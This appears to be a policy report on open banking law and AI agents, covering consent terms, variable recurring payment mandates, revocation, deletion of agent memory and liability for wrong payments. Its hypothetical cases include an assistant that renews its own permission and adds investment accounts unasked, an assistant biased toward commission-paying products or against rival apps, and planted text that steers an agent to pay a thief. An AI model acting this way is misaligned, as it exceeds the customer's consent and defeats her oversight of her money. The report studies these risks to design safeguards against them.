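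Banks can reasonably object to a shared register because one bad decision could admit a harmful operator everywhere, and they may have to deal with the customers it harms. But a bank can protect itself without a separate register. It could accept the shared register's finding about who operates an agent and still suspend that agent when it has evidence of a specific danger. It should then report the evidence to the register, so that other banks don't have to learn of the problem from their own customers' losses.

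## What does the customer consent to?

An open banking consent specifies a company, the data it may fetch, the purpose and how long the permission lasts. These terms can stay the same for years for a budgeting app, but an AI assistant can go beyond its stated purpose in one conversation. It may also be able to renew or widen its own permission without the customer noticing.

### What a consent fixes

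The CFPB's 2024 rule, which never took effect, contains an unusually full list of consent terms. Before fetching a customer's transactions, an app would have had to show her a disclosure that named the app and her bank, described the service she had asked for, listed the categories of data involved, and explained how long collection would last and how to withdraw consent. Her signature would have authorized collection for at most a year, after which the app would have needed a new one.

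The rule also limited the app to collecting, using and keeping only the data reasonably necessary for the service she had requested. Targeted advertising, cross-selling and selling the data did not count as part of that service. A budgeting app could use her transactions to draw up her budget, improve the budgeting tool and detect fraud, but not to target her with credit card offers.

Under PSD2, a licensed provider may similarly use account data only for the service the customer explicitly requested, but the directive sets no end date for her consent.

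A bank can enforce the scope and the expiry date through the token, but whether the company uses the data only for the agreed purpose depends on its honesty and on whoever supervises it. With a budgeting app, an outsider can at least compare what the company does with what it promised.

### Logging in again every 90 days

European law provided a regular check in another way, through strong customer authentication. The customer must prove her identity with at least two independent factors: something she knows, such as a password, something she has, such as her phone, or something she is, such as a fingerprint. PSD2 requires this each time she opens a payment account online, directly or through an app, according to PayTechLaw's *Revised regulatory technical standards on strong customer authentication*. Applied literally, the rule would have made her authenticate every day for a budget that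 updates overnight.

The EBA therefore created an exemption. A bank could skip the check if the app received only the balance and recent transactions, with no sensitive payment data, and the customer had authenticated at the first access and at least every 90 days after that.

This was a security check rather than a consent, because it showed that the account holder was still there but not whether she still wanted the app to see her account. In practice, the connection continued only if she completed the check at the bank, which often competed with the app.

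The Paypers' *The detrimental impact of SCA and 90 day reauthentication* presents figures that the Financial Data and Technology Association (FDATA), a lobby group for financial technology companies, collected from its members in mid-2020. Members lost between 13% and 65% of their customers at the repeat login, depending on the business model. At one company, 32.7% of users did not authenticate again. Of the rest, 40% did so at day 90 and the others reconnected later, so only about 27% of all users kept an unbroken service. More than half of those who did not authenticate again opened the app afterwards, so they presumably still wanted the service.

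FDATA was campaigning against the rule, and its figures don't show how many customers would have left anyway. But even half of these losses would be a lot to accept for a security check on read access.

The losses were worst, close to 100%, at banks that admitted apps through a modified version of the customer website, because the customer had to be present every time data moved. Similarly, admitting identified agents to ordinary websites won't help much with unattended tasks if every visit requires the customer's phone.

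British and European regulators both relaxed the rule. The EBA (2022) kept the login at the bank but extended the interval to 180 days. It also made the exemption compulsory, because banks had been applying it inconsistently. In Britain, the FCA's *PS21/19* (2021) had already required apps to reconfirm consent with their customers directly. Apps must do this every 90 days, and banks can then choose whether to drop the repeat login, according to Hogan Lovells' *SCA-RTS*.

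| | What keeps access to data going | How often | Where she does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, original rule | Strong authentication | 90 days | At the bank |
| EU, current rule | Strong authentication | 180 days | At the bank |
| UK, current rule | Reconfirming her consent | 90 days | In the app |
| US, 2024 rule (paused) | A new authorisation | One year | With the app or its aggregator |

The EU's rule may change again. In 2023 the European Commission proposed a Payment Services Regulation that would move the repeat check from the bank to the app. According to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026), the Council adopted its position on the regulation on 29 October 2026, and Parliament had yet to vote.

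The British rule at least makes the company ask the right question, which is whether the customer still wants the app to see her account. The rule's weakness is that the company benefits if she says yes.

Neither method ensures that she understands what she is agreeing to. Many of the lapsed customers in FDATA's example returned to the app, which suggests that some had not realised that ignoring the prompt would disconnect it. In a study of phone app permissions, *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the people they surveyed online correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. People may take more care with a bank account, but designing a system that depends on this would be rash.

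### A mandate with fixed limits

Under PSD2, a customer normally authenticates each payment. With Britain's variable recurring payment (VRP), she authenticates once, and a payment company can then start payments without her, within limits she has agreed to. VRP is the closest existing model in open banking for an AI agent that makes payments without the customer present.

Open Banking Limited's *VRP Payments with SCA exemption* (2026) lists the standard limits: the payee's name and account, a maximum for each payment, a maximum for each period and an expiry date, which the customer may leave open. She can change any limits the payment company suggests, and her bank then displays the limits while she authenticates. The payment company must keep its payments within them, and the bank must reject any payment that falls outside them, according to Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments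 / Sweeping FAQs*. The bank's check protects the customer even if the company's software malfunctions.

Suppose she allows payments to her electricity supplier of up to £200 each and £500 per calendar month.

| Payment | Month's total if it goes through | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| £180 | £180 | Pays |
| £190 | £370 | Pays |
| £200 | £570 | Refuses |
| £130 | £500 | Pays |

The £200 payment is within the single-payment limit, but it would take the month's total to £570. The last payment goes through because it uses up the allowance exactly.

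If the supplier refunds the £190, the original payment still counts towards her monthly limit. If she sets up the mandate in the middle of a month, the bank reduces that month's limit in proportion, so starting on 16 June would give her about £250 until July. The limit also applies to each mandate separately. If she forgets this one and sets up another for the same supplier through a different company, up to £1,000 a month can leave her account.

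The 90-day rule doesn't apply to these mandates. A British app must ask the customer every 90 days whether it may keep reading her balance, but a mandate to take £500 a month can run for years without anyone asking her again. The bank isn't allowed to cut off access just because nobody has used the mandate. The lighter treatment of mandates makes some sense because the limits cap what she can lose, whereas nothing comparable caps what a company can do with data it already holds. A mandate for an agent should probably still have an end date, since the customer may forget that the agent exists.

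Britain's nine largest banks must offer these mandates free for "sweeping", which means moving money between a customer's own accounts. Other uses depend on commercial agreements. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) reports that payments have begun this year under a new industry scheme. The government also proposes a right of access that would require a bank to let a payment company lodge a mandate for a series of payments.

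### When the agent chooses the payee

An AI agent could operate the electricity mandate almost as safely as a script, because the agent has so little to decide. But suppose the customer asks her assistant to keep the house stocked with supplies, and gives it the same limits without naming a payee.

The British standard doesn't allow this unattended, because it treats her as having explicitly consented to each payment only if the payee is fixed. Open Banking Limited's *VRP Payments with delegated SCA* (2022) describes a version that leaves the payee open. In that version, the payment company authenticates her for every payment under a contract with her bank, and her approval covers one amount and one payee, so she would again have to approve each purchase.

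If a bank did let the agent choose the payee alone, the limits would still stop some errors.

| What goes wrong | Electricity supplier fixed as payee | Agent chooses the payee |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads £18.00 as £1,800 | Bank refuses | Bank refuses |
| Agent keeps paying in a loop | Payments end at £500 | Payments end at £500 |
| Agent pays a £150 bill twice | Both go through, and the supplier can credit her | Both go through |
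| Agent buys the wrong item for £90 | Hardly arises | Goes through |
| Agent believes a fake shop and pays it £180 | Bank refuses | Goes through |
| Planted text tells the agent to pay a thief £200 | Bank refuses | Goes through |

The caps on amounts limit the size of a mistake, but fixing the payee keeps the money away from strangers. In the worst month under the electricity mandate, the supplier holds £500 of the customer's money and she has to ask for some of it back. Without a named payee, the same £500 could go to a thief, and she could lose £6,000 in a year if she didn't check her statements.

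Payment companies' own safeguards don't close this gap. Plaid's *What are Variable Recurring Payments (VRPs)?* describes a limit of five payments per mandate per minute, and a key that prevents the same payment from going through twice. An agent could spend the £500 in three payments without reaching the rate limit. The key stops a repeated request, but if the agent has no record of paying a bill and creates a new request, the system would treat it as a separate payment.

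A list of approved shops would be a reasonable compromise. The customer could set up a mandate for each of ten shops and let the agent choose among them. But each mandate has its own limit, so ten limits of £500 a month would expose her to £5,000 a month. She would need one limit across all ten mandates, which the British standard doesn't provide.

It is also unclear whether she has legally consented to a payment whose details the agent chose. Under PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, as the law firm Ashurst notes. Someone who confirms an ordinary purchase approves the payee, the amount and the timing together. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* explains that an agent's payment may instead result from software interpreting standing objectives. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, expects disputes to depend increasingly on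 whether the customer authorised each of those details and whether anybody can prove it.

In its consultation, the British government asks whether the rules on authentication and consent need updating for payments by agents. It also plans to revoke the detailed regulations on strong customer authentication, which reduced fraud but burdened customers, so that the FCA can write more flexible rules. In October the FCA said it would develop a framework for agents in finance that includes delegated authority, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Liability for a wrong payment made within the limits is a separate question.

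### Purposes that emerge in conversation

When customers consent to an agent reading their data, the purpose is the hardest term to specify in advance. FDX gives the example of a customer who uses the same assistant for budgeting today, comparing mortgages tomorrow and reducing her taxes next quarter. Apps with several functions already exist, and some ask at the start for every kind of data they might need, but their developers know the functions when they register the app. With an assistant, the customer determines the purpose each time she asks a question.

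The limit in the CFPB's rule depends on how broadly the requested service is described. If the service is "budgeting", the assistant needs a new consent when the customer asks about mortgages and another when she asks about tax. If it is "help with my finances", almost all her data is reasonably necessary. Companies will prefer the broader description.

The rule's restrictions on advertising, cross-selling and selling data are harder to get around, because they depend less on how a company describes its service. But they may not cover an assistant that, when a customer asks for a recommendation, favours products that pay its maker a commission.

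The exemptions from strong authentication also provide some protection, though this is largely unintended. In Britain and the EU, unattended access to an account covers only the balance and the last 90 days of transactions. An assistant that needed five years of records would have to ask the customer to authenticate again. American scopes have no such general limit.

### An assistant that renews its own permission

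The assistant may also be the one answering the consent screen. In FDX's example, an assistant manages a budgeting app's connection for a customer. Over the three years after her only instruction, it renews the permission and adds her investment accounts without anyone asking her.

Renewals exist partly to catch connections that people have forgotten. They no longer do that when the assistant handles them, but the bank still records what appears to be a fresh decision every year. This may be worse than a permission with no end date, because it creates evidence of a choice the customer never made.

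The European login at the bank makes it harder for an agent to consent in the customer's place, because it requires two factors and an agent on a company's server has neither her phone nor her fingerprint. An agent on her own phone might get further, for example by reading a code from her messages. Under the British method, the app has to confirm the consent with her. If the app is the assistant and also answers for her, the company is in effect giving itself permission.

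It makes sense to treat renewing a permission differently from widening it. The customer told the assistant to keep the connection going, so a clear notice of the renewal, with an easy way to object, may be enough. But she never agreed to share her investment accounts. The assistant may have judged her goals correctly, but its maker might also profit from the extra data, and she can't notice this conflict of interest if nobody tells her about the request. The CFPB's rule required the consumer's own signature on a new authorisation. Because the rule never took effect, no court or regulator has had to decide whether her software could sign for her.

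### Approval requests that nobody reads

Asking the customer to approve everything would prevent these problems only if she read the requests. Suppose an assistant takes 20 actions a day at her bank and asks about each one. After a month she has answered 600 prompts, nearly all for harmless actions, and has learned to approve them without reading.

Hospitals have had the same problem for years. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of the warnings doctors see when they prescribe medicines electronically, and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many overrides were sensible because the warnings were often irrelevant, but frequent irrelevant warnings make an important one easier to miss. Bank customers seem unlikely to be more attentive than doctors.

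People don't want to hand over the decision completely, either. Only about 2% of British consumers say they are comfortable with AI making fully autonomous decisions for them, according to techUK (2026), a trade association for technology companies. So they may well want the right to approve actions but use it carelessly.

Even an attentive customer can approve only what she sees. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), experts who met for a three-day workshop warn against counting a person who is nominally "in the loop" as oversight. That person needs to understand the situation and be able to intervene, but may see only the final output when the mistake happened several steps earlier. A customer asked to approve £180 for a home supplies shop sees the price and the name, but not that the agent found the shop through text that a criminal had planted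 on a review site.

### Asking fewer and better questions

Fitting the permission to the task could reduce the number of prompts. If the customer asks whether she is paying too much for insurance, her bank could issue a token that covers a year of payments to insurers and expires after an hour. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that work roughly like this. MiniScope, for example, selects permissions that cover an agent's proposed plan, and other systems issue tokens whose scope matches the meaning of the task. But an agent often can't tell what it needs until it has started looking. If a language model chooses the scope, a misunderstood request produces the wrong permission as well as the wrong answer. Banks would also have to offer much finer scopes than the clusters of data that North American APIs have traditionally used.

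Signed mandates provide proof by recording what the customer has allowed, as do the delegation tokens that South and colleagues propose. Some of the new agent payment protocols use signed mandates. In SUDP, another system that Zhou and Zhang describe, a custodian holds the customer's credentials and carries out only the operation she approved, so the agent has no password to misuse. But a signature shows what she agreed to, not whether the result is what she wanted. An agent told to buy the cheapest flight to Rome can follow its mandate exactly and book one that leaves at five in the morning with two changes.

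Recording the goal as well as the limits would help in a dispute. A report summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard recommends recording what an agent is trying to achieve, for whom and why. It is less clear that a bank could use this record before paying, since Freshfields (2026) lists ensuring that a payment matches the payer's instructions among payment firms' unsolved problems.

Banks already ask for fresh approval of some risky acts, and FDX mentions extra authentication for high-risk actions by agents as an idea under discussion. Asking only for those approvals could remove most of the 600 prompts. But somebody has to define "risky", and a fixed threshold is easy to avoid. If payments of £200 or more need approval, a criminal who controls the agent will request £199. Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful one, as when an agent reads a bank statement and then sends an email.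 Some of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey track an agent's history and block dangerous combinations, but a bank can't see what the agent does in the customer's email.

Bank of America's answer, that a person should approve money leaving an account, is easier to explain and enforce. Approval can also be quick. TrueLayer's *The three levels of agentic autonomy and how Pay by Bank fits in*, from a company that sells bank payments, describes an agent that finds a band for a wedding and asks the customer to approve a £200 deposit. She approves it with one tap, without visiting her bank, because she has already authorised a mandate up to a set amount. Most people would read that prompt, but they would pay less attention to the fortieth one about groceries. The rule is also stricter than the limits British banks already place on ordinary software under a VRP. And it misses harm that involves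 no payment to anyone else, as when an agent moves a customer's rent money into a savings account that she can't withdraw from until next month.

Banks could adapt a more selective rule from the VRP standard. When a customer sets up a mandate, her bank will usually add the payee to her list of trusted payees, and any later change to that list requires strong authentication. A bank could let an agent pay anyone on the list up to one shared monthly limit. Only the customer could add a payee, raise the limit or give the agent access to more data, and she would have to use an authentication factor that the agent can't supply. She would see fewer prompts, and each would be about something new. This would work well for bills and regular shopping. An agent looking for bargains in unfamiliar shops would still have to interrupt her often, but those shops are also the most likely to be fake.

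## What happens when permission is withdrawn?

When a customer disconnects an app, her bank stops sending it new data. The app can often keep what it already has, and payments that the bank has accepted usually go ahead. This rarely matters much for a budgeting app. But an AI agent may have built up a memory of her finances, scheduled payments and passed work to other software, so a lot more can continue after she disconnects it.

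Under screen scraping, even stopping a company from collecting new data was awkward. If she had given her bank password to a budgeting app, a tax program and a mortgage broker, the only sure way to cut off the broker was to change the password, which also cut off the other two. The bank couldn't give her a list of the companies that had her password.

### How a bank cancels a token

With OAuth she can drop the broker alone, because each connection has its own token. The process runs roughly like this:

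1. She chooses "disconnect" in the broker's app or on her bank's page of connected companies.
2. If she does it in the app, the broker or its aggregator asks the bank to cancel the token. If she does it at the bank, the bank cancels the token itself.
3. The bank also cancels the refresh token, a longer-lasting code that the app uses to obtain new access tokens. Otherwise the app could simply request another.
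4. The app's next request fails.
5. The bank or the broker, whichever did not receive her instruction, learns of it from the other.

The last step, telling the other parties that permission has been withdrawn, is easy to neglect. An app that gets only a failed request can't tell whether the customer has left, her permission has expired or the bank has a fault, and if it guesses wrong it will pester her to reconnect. The CFPB's paused 2024 rule would have required the bank to notify the company behind the app, and the company to notify the bank, its aggregator and anyone else it had given the data to.

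Cancelling a token doesn't always end access immediately. Some banks check their records each time an app presents a token, so a cancelled one fails immediately. Others issue signed tokens that their systems accept without a lookup until the token expires. This is faster, but a cancelled token may keep working for a few minutes or longer.

### Dashboards at the bank

Many banks already have a page where customers can see and cancel their connections. The EU's new Payment Services Regulation would make such a page compulsory. Parliament still has to approve the regulation, and Berryman reports that the chair of its economic committee said she would recommend accepting the text unamended. The measures will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Radiocor's *Ue*, so banks probably have until at least mid-2028.

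The compromise text that the Council of the EU circulated in April 2026 requires the dashboard to show, for each company:

- its name, the account it can reach and the purpose
- the kinds of data it receives
- when she gave her consent and how long it lasts
- the dates on which it accessed her data

She could withdraw any consent free of charge and change her mind within 48 hours. The dashboard would keep a record of withdrawn and expired consents for two years.

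Apps worry that banks will use these pages to scare customers away from competitors. A bank could write "This company accessed your data 365 times last year" in red letters, which would be true of any budgeting app that updates daily. The text therefore requires clear and neutral information, forbids discouraging language and bars banks from prompting customers to withdraw permission. A drawback of the last rule is that a bank could not suggest that a customer disconnect an app she has forgotten about. The rule still seems sensible while banks compete with the apps on the list, though a regulator could perhaps write a standard reminder for all banks to use.

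The prohibition applies only to banks. FDX expects that AI assistants that manage customers' consents may also revoke them. A company that makes both an assistant and a budgeting tool would have an obvious reason to have the assistant recommend disconnecting a rival's tool.

A dashboard also has gaps. The bank displays what the company has told it and may not verify the consent itself, so the stated purpose could be as vague as "help with my finances". A second agent that received the data from the first might not appear. An agent that logs in with her password won't appear at all, and it would keep its access even if she revoked every permission listed.

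### Access, actions and data

A customer who presses "disconnect" may want new data to stop flowing, unfinished actions to stop, or the company to delete what it has. Open banking handles the first well and the other two only partly.

| | New data | Actions already begun | Data already received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the password | Stops for every company that used it | Continue | Stays |
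| Cancelling a token | Stops for one company | Continue | Stays |
| US 2024 rule (paused) | Stops for one company | Outside the rule | The company may keep only what the requested service still needs |
| EU text of April 2026 | Stops for one company | Later payments in a series lose their authorisation, but an order the bank has received usually stands | The company must stop using it and then delete it, unless she chooses otherwise |

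The American exception for data the service still needs reflects how people use apps. FDX points out that someone who disconnects her bank from a payments app probably doesn't expect the app to forget her account number. But the company makes the first judgement about what its service needs, which is a weakness. Under the European text, the customer makes that choice. This is better, though some people will be surprised to lose three years of budgets. The company must not delete anything during the 48 hours the customer has to change her mind.

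For now, neither duty is in force. EU data protection law already lets people have their data erased in many cases, but they have to ask. In the United States, whether companies must delete data depends mostly on contracts and state privacy laws, and FDX's technical standards have not focused on retention or deletion.

### An assistant's memory

Suppose a customer has used an AI assistant for six months. It reads her current account through the bank's API and can make payments within a limit. It has scheduled a £600 transfer to her landlord for tomorrow and has asked a second agent, run by an insurance comparison company, to find her cheaper home insurance. She then uses her bank's dashboard to disconnect the assistant.

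The assistant can no longer fetch transactions, but it still has the ones it already fetched. FDX describes an agent that keeps six months of transactions in a vector store and consults it whenever the customer asks a question. A vector store is a database that finds stored information by similarity of meaning. If the company labelled each entry with its source, it can find and delete the entries that came from the bank.

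Summaries are a harder case. The memory might contain the note "spends about £400 a month on food and is probably saving for a house". The first half came from her transactions, and the second may have come partly from a conversation. The European text requires the company to delete data it "received" because of her consent, but the company generated this note itself. On a narrow reading, the company could delete every transaction and keep everything it had worked out from them, which would defeat much of the purpose of the requirement.

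The 48-hour period is also awkward for an assistant, because the company must stop using the data immediately but must not delete it yet. A conventional app can hide a page, but an assistant has to keep the transactions, and anything based on them, out of every answer, including answers to questions that don't mention the bank.

If the app sent raw transactions to an outside company's model, that company may also still have copies. FDX describes a better design in which the app asks the model a narrower question, such as how to categorise a merchant code, without sending the transactions. This leaves less data to delete when permission is withdrawn.

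Her transactions are hardest to delete once a company has trained a model on them. Training adjusts a very large number of values slightly in response to each example, so there is no entry to remove. Retraining the model without her data would work, but no company will do that every time somebody disconnects. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed splitting the training data among several component models, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. The company has to plan for this in advance, and splitting the data can make the model less accurate.

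A regulator can order a company to destroy a model, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app that had trained facial recognition on its users' pictures. That is a reasonable penalty for misusing data, but it is unworkable as a routine response to customers who withdraw permission. It is much easier to keep bank data out of training in the first place. The Council of the EU text keeps PSD2's limit on using account data for other purposes, which would probably rule out training a general-purpose model on that data.

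### Tomorrow's transfer

The landlord may still get the £600, depending on whether the assistant has already sent the instruction to the bank. If it was planning to send it in the morning, the bank will reject its token and no money will move. If it has already lodged a future-dated payment, the bank has everything it needs and will pay tomorrow without checking the token.

She can probably still stop the payment herself. Under the Council of the EU text, a customer may revoke a payment scheduled for an agreed day until the end of the business day before, which gives her a few hours. But the text bars her from revoking an order once she has allowed a payment company to initiate it, and it isn't obvious which rule should take precedence when an agent's company scheduled the payment. After the deadline, she can revoke it only if everyone involved agrees, including the landlord if a payment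 company initiated the transfer.

She disconnected the assistant first, so it can no longer cancel the transfer. Cancelling requires the same token the assistant used to arrange the transfer.

A payment in progress when permission is withdrawn is worse. Suppose the assistant tried to pay her electricity supplier £150 at one minute to three and got no reply. As Zhou and Zhang explain, revocation prevents a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. Somebody has to ask the bank, and until it answers, any software that tracks her spending limit should count the £150 as possibly spent.

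### The task passed to a second agent

The assistant sent the insurance agent a list of her policy payments in a message. Cancelling the assistant's token doesn't affect that list, so the agent can go on comparing quotes. It may also have already sent her details to six insurers, and no bank can undo that.

If the insurance agent can also read the customer's account, whether it keeps that access depends on how it got it. A token that the bank derived from the assistant's can end when the assistant's does, provided the bank recorded the connection. A token that the customer approved separately will keep working. She may want that, or she may have forgotten about it.

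*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey of early proposals for delegation between agents, finds that they generally preserve a record of the whole chain, narrow the permission at each step, tie it to a particular task and leave evidence for an audit. The survey treats this as an intuition that a few early sources share, not a settled consensus. Narrow permissions limit the damage if a withdrawal never reaches the second agent, and the record of the chain shows which agents the withdrawal has to reach.

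The simplest rule, cancelling everything further down the chain, would cause problems when an agent works for more than one party, as agents often do. For example, a bookkeeping agent might have access to a customer's current account through her assistant and to her business account through her accountant's software. If she drops the assistant, shutting down the bookkeeping agent would interrupt the accountant's work, but leaving it running would let it keep reading her current account.

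*VERA* (2026) handles this case by revoking a single link between agents. The shared agent stays in use as long as at least one independent line of authorisation is valid, and anyone relying on its authority can check signed evidence without consulting a central register. In the example, the bookkeeper should lose access to the current account and keep access to the business one. This is the right result if she has just lost interest in the assistant. If she distrusts the bookkeeper, she needs to cancel both links, which she can do only if someone shows her that both exist.

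Waiting for a formal cancellation may also be too slow. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may use at a given moment. If the assistant starts behaving strangely, this separation would let a bank or another service restrict the insurance agent too, before anyone decides whether to revoke its credentials. After a false alarm, a temporary restriction is easier to reverse than a revocation.

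### Tokens that expire in minutes

All of these schemes require several companies to pass on and obey a message. Short-lived tokens are a backstop because access ends soon even if the message gets lost. If an agent makes one request per second and never receives notice of a withdrawal, it could make up to 300 more requests with a five-minute token, or up to 86,400 with a 24-hour token.

A five-minute delay is tolerable for reading a balance but much too long for payments, because a transfer takes seconds. A bank should check its own records for permission before each payment, however recently it issued the token. Short-lived tokens also don't affect data that has already left the bank. An agent halfway through a long task will stall if it can't get a new token.

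Companies also need a reason to comply when permission is withdrawn. In Zhang and Xu's proposal, an agent that ignores the withdrawal loses its protection against being blocked by a bank or shop.

### Records of what was unfinished

A customer can't stop a task she doesn't know about, so agents have to record what they have started and whom they have asked for help. But keeping these records conflicts with deleting her data. A log of everything the assistant read would be a second copy of her bank statements, and Jenkins and colleagues warn that logging for accountability can itself become surveillance. They suggest, among other things, different retention periods for routine data and for evidence a regulator might need. The log could show that the assistant read 180 transactions on 3 March and passed 12 to an insurance agent, without listing them. If she later disputed a payment, the bank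 would still have the transactions.

With such records, when she disconnected an agent, her bank could first block new payments and data requests, then show her the £600 transfer and ask whether to cancel it. The assistant's company could list the tasks it had passed on, tell the other agents to stop, and report which ones had confirmed. Computer scientists call the point at which no work is still running "quiescence", and *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents that delegate tasks. The dashboard could say "disconnecting" until the agents reached that point and "disconnected" afterwards. If an agent never replied, she would at least know which company to call.

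## Who bears the loss when something goes wrong?

In Europe, a bank must refund a payment that its customer did not authorise, usually by the end of the next business day. The bank can then recover the money from a payment firm that was at fault. American banks must also refund unauthorised payments, but a payment generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave someone access to her account and that person misused it. In both systems, who bears the loss therefore depends on what the customer authorised, which is often hard to establish when she has told an AI agent to use its judgement.

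### Europe's order of payment

Suppose a customer finds a €1,000 payment that she never agreed to, and a licensed payment firm started it. Under PSD2, the process runs like this:

1. She tells her bank without undue delay, and within 13 months at the latest (Article 71).
2. The bank refunds her by the end of the next business day (Article 73).
3. The payment firm must prove that the payment went through authentication, and that neither faulty records nor a technical failure on its side affected it (Article 72).
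4. If the firm is liable, it must immediately compensate the bank (also Article 73).

Under EBA's *Article 73*, the bank must refund the customer before any dispute between the companies is settled, even if the payment firm caused the loss. She doesn't have to work out which of them made the mistake. She also doesn't bear the burden of proof, which helps her because she can't inspect either company's systems. A log showing that someone used her login is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorised the payment.

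She may still bear some or all of the loss under Article 74. If a thief used her stolen card or login, she pays at most €50, and nothing if she couldn't have detected the theft beforehand. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent in protecting her login. If the bank didn't require strong customer authentication, she pays nothing unless she acted fraudulently.

The bank's right to compensation is of little use if the firm that owes it has no money. A firm that only starts payments needs just €50,000 of initial capital under Article 7 of the directive (EUR-Lex, 2025). Fifty losses of €1,000 would use that up. Article 5 therefore requires professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. For a firm that starts payments, the cover must meet its liabilities for unauthorised and badly executed payments. A firm that only reads accounts must be covered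 against claims by banks and customers over unauthorised or fraudulent access to account data. The minimum cover depends partly on the value of the payments a firm starts or the number of customers it serves.

Article 90 applies the same order of payment when a payment firm's instruction is not carried out correctly, for example because a payment never arrives. Article 92 lets the bank recover the loss from other payment companies and intermediaries that caused it.

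These rules don't protect a customer who gives the wrong instruction. If she enters the wrong account number, Article 88 treats the payment as correctly executed, and her bank only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. An agent that copies the wrong number from an invoice could leave her in the same position.

### The American rule on shared access

In the United States, Regulation E limits how much a customer can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers. Her share of the loss depends mainly on how quickly she reports the problem, according to eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*. Suppose she learns on Monday morning that a thief has her password, and he takes $300 that afternoon and another $700 a week later.

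If she tells the bank within two business days, she loses at most $50, and the bank can stop the second transfer. If she waits ten days, she can lose $50 plus the $700 transfer, capped at $500, but only if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented that transfer. If she ignores her bank statement for more than 60 days, she can lose the full amount of later transfers that a timely report would have stopped.

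These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the customer starts without actual authority and without benefit to her. It excludes transfers by anyone she "furnished" with an access device, such as a card or a code, until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Under the official commentary, for example, she is fully liable for the transfers of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority she gave.

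This exclusion put customers who used screen scraping in a weak position. According to *Open Banking, APIs, and Liability Issues*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, a customer who gave an aggregator her login had furnished an access device. The firm thought a token for reading data was probably not an access device, because nobody could use it to start a transfer, but it found the law unclear on tokens that allow payments. Banks would probably argue that a customer who told them to issue a payment token had furnished access just as if she had shared her password. If they are right, a customer is no better protected from an agent's mistakes when it uses an approved channel than when it logs in with her password.

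In 2021 the CFPB issued guidance, now part of its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, that narrowed the exclusion. If a customer shares her login with a lender and a criminal steals it from the lender's computers, the criminal's transfers are unauthorised. A customer also has not furnished her password if a criminal tricks her into revealing it. Her carelessness can't increase her liability, and a contract can't take away her rights under the law. The FAQs are guidance on complying with Regulation E and do not have the regulation's legal force.

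The 2024 rule under Section 1033 left banks and third parties to divide losses between themselves through contracts and other private arrangements. Banks objected that they would have to refund customers for fraud that began at companies they had not chosen. The CFPB replied that existing law already protected consumers. That protection gets a customer her money back, at least for ordinary theft, but doesn't help a bank that refunds her and then finds that the app has no money to reimburse it. The CFPB's overview of the rule lists an information security programme among third parties' duties, but not liability insurance.

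### Four losses of 1,000

In each of the four cases below, a customer loses €1,000 in Europe or $1,000 in the United States and reports the payment as soon as she sees it.

| What goes wrong | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a password stolen from an aggregator | The bank refunds her and can recover from the aggregator | The bank refunds at least $950, and may recover under a contract or by suing |
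| A licensed payment firm sends the wrong amount | The bank refunds her and the firm compensates the bank, unless she approved the wrong amount | The bank must investigate, but its duty to refund is uncertain |
| An AI agent pays the wrong bill | Depends on what she approved | She probably bears the loss |
| Hidden text leads an AI agent to pay a stranger | Unclear | Unclear |

**The stolen password** is the easiest case. The customer didn't consent to the thief's payment, and she could hardly have detected a theft from the aggregator's computers. A European bank might argue that she was grossly negligent in sharing her password, but this argument is weak if the aggregator was licensed, since PSD2 lets licensed firms rely on the bank's own login procedure. It is stronger if she gave the password to an unknown developer's agent. Strong customer authentication should also have stopped a thief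 who had only the password.

Suppose a customer asks a payment firm to send her plumber €200, but its software submits **the wrong amount**, €1,200. PSD2 forbids the firm to change the amount or the payee, and Article 97 requires authentication that ties her approval to a specific amount and payee. Her bank should therefore show her the €1,200 before she approves it. If she overlooks the error and approves the payment, the bank has good evidence that she consented, and her claim against the firm depends on their contract.

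American law requires a bank to investigate and correct an "incorrect" transfer, under rules separate from those on unauthorised transfers. But a bank that sent exactly what the payment firm requested could argue that the transfer was correct. The CFPB explains that a company can also count as a financial institution if it issues a customer an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers. If the payment firm meets those conditions, the customer could ask it to investigate its own mistake.

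**The wrong bill** is a harder case. Suppose she tells her agent to pay the gas bill, and it pays a repair bill addressed to the previous tenant. If she had set up a mandate that named only the gas company, a European bank should have refused the payment and would have to refund it. If she approved the payment in her bank's app, she authorised it, even if she trusted the agent and didn't read the details.

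The case is harder if the mandate lets the agent choose which household bills to pay. The customer consented to payments that the agent selected, but she never wanted this one. If a licensed firm runs the agent, the firm must show that no technical breakdown "or other deficiency" in its service affected the payment. Misreading "gas" could be a deficiency, or it could be a poor choice within the discretion she gave the agent. PSD2 doesn't settle which, because it was written for payment firms that transmit customers' decisions rather than make them.

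Regulation E is clearer, but worse for the customer. It defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so the agent can't be the person who started the transfer. If the company behind the agent started it, the customer had probably given that company access, in which case the transfer wouldn't count as unauthorised. If she started it herself, using the agent as a tool, it wouldn't count as unauthorised either. The Ninth Circuit's view of Perplexity's assistant as a tool would support the second reading, although the judges were interpreting a different law.

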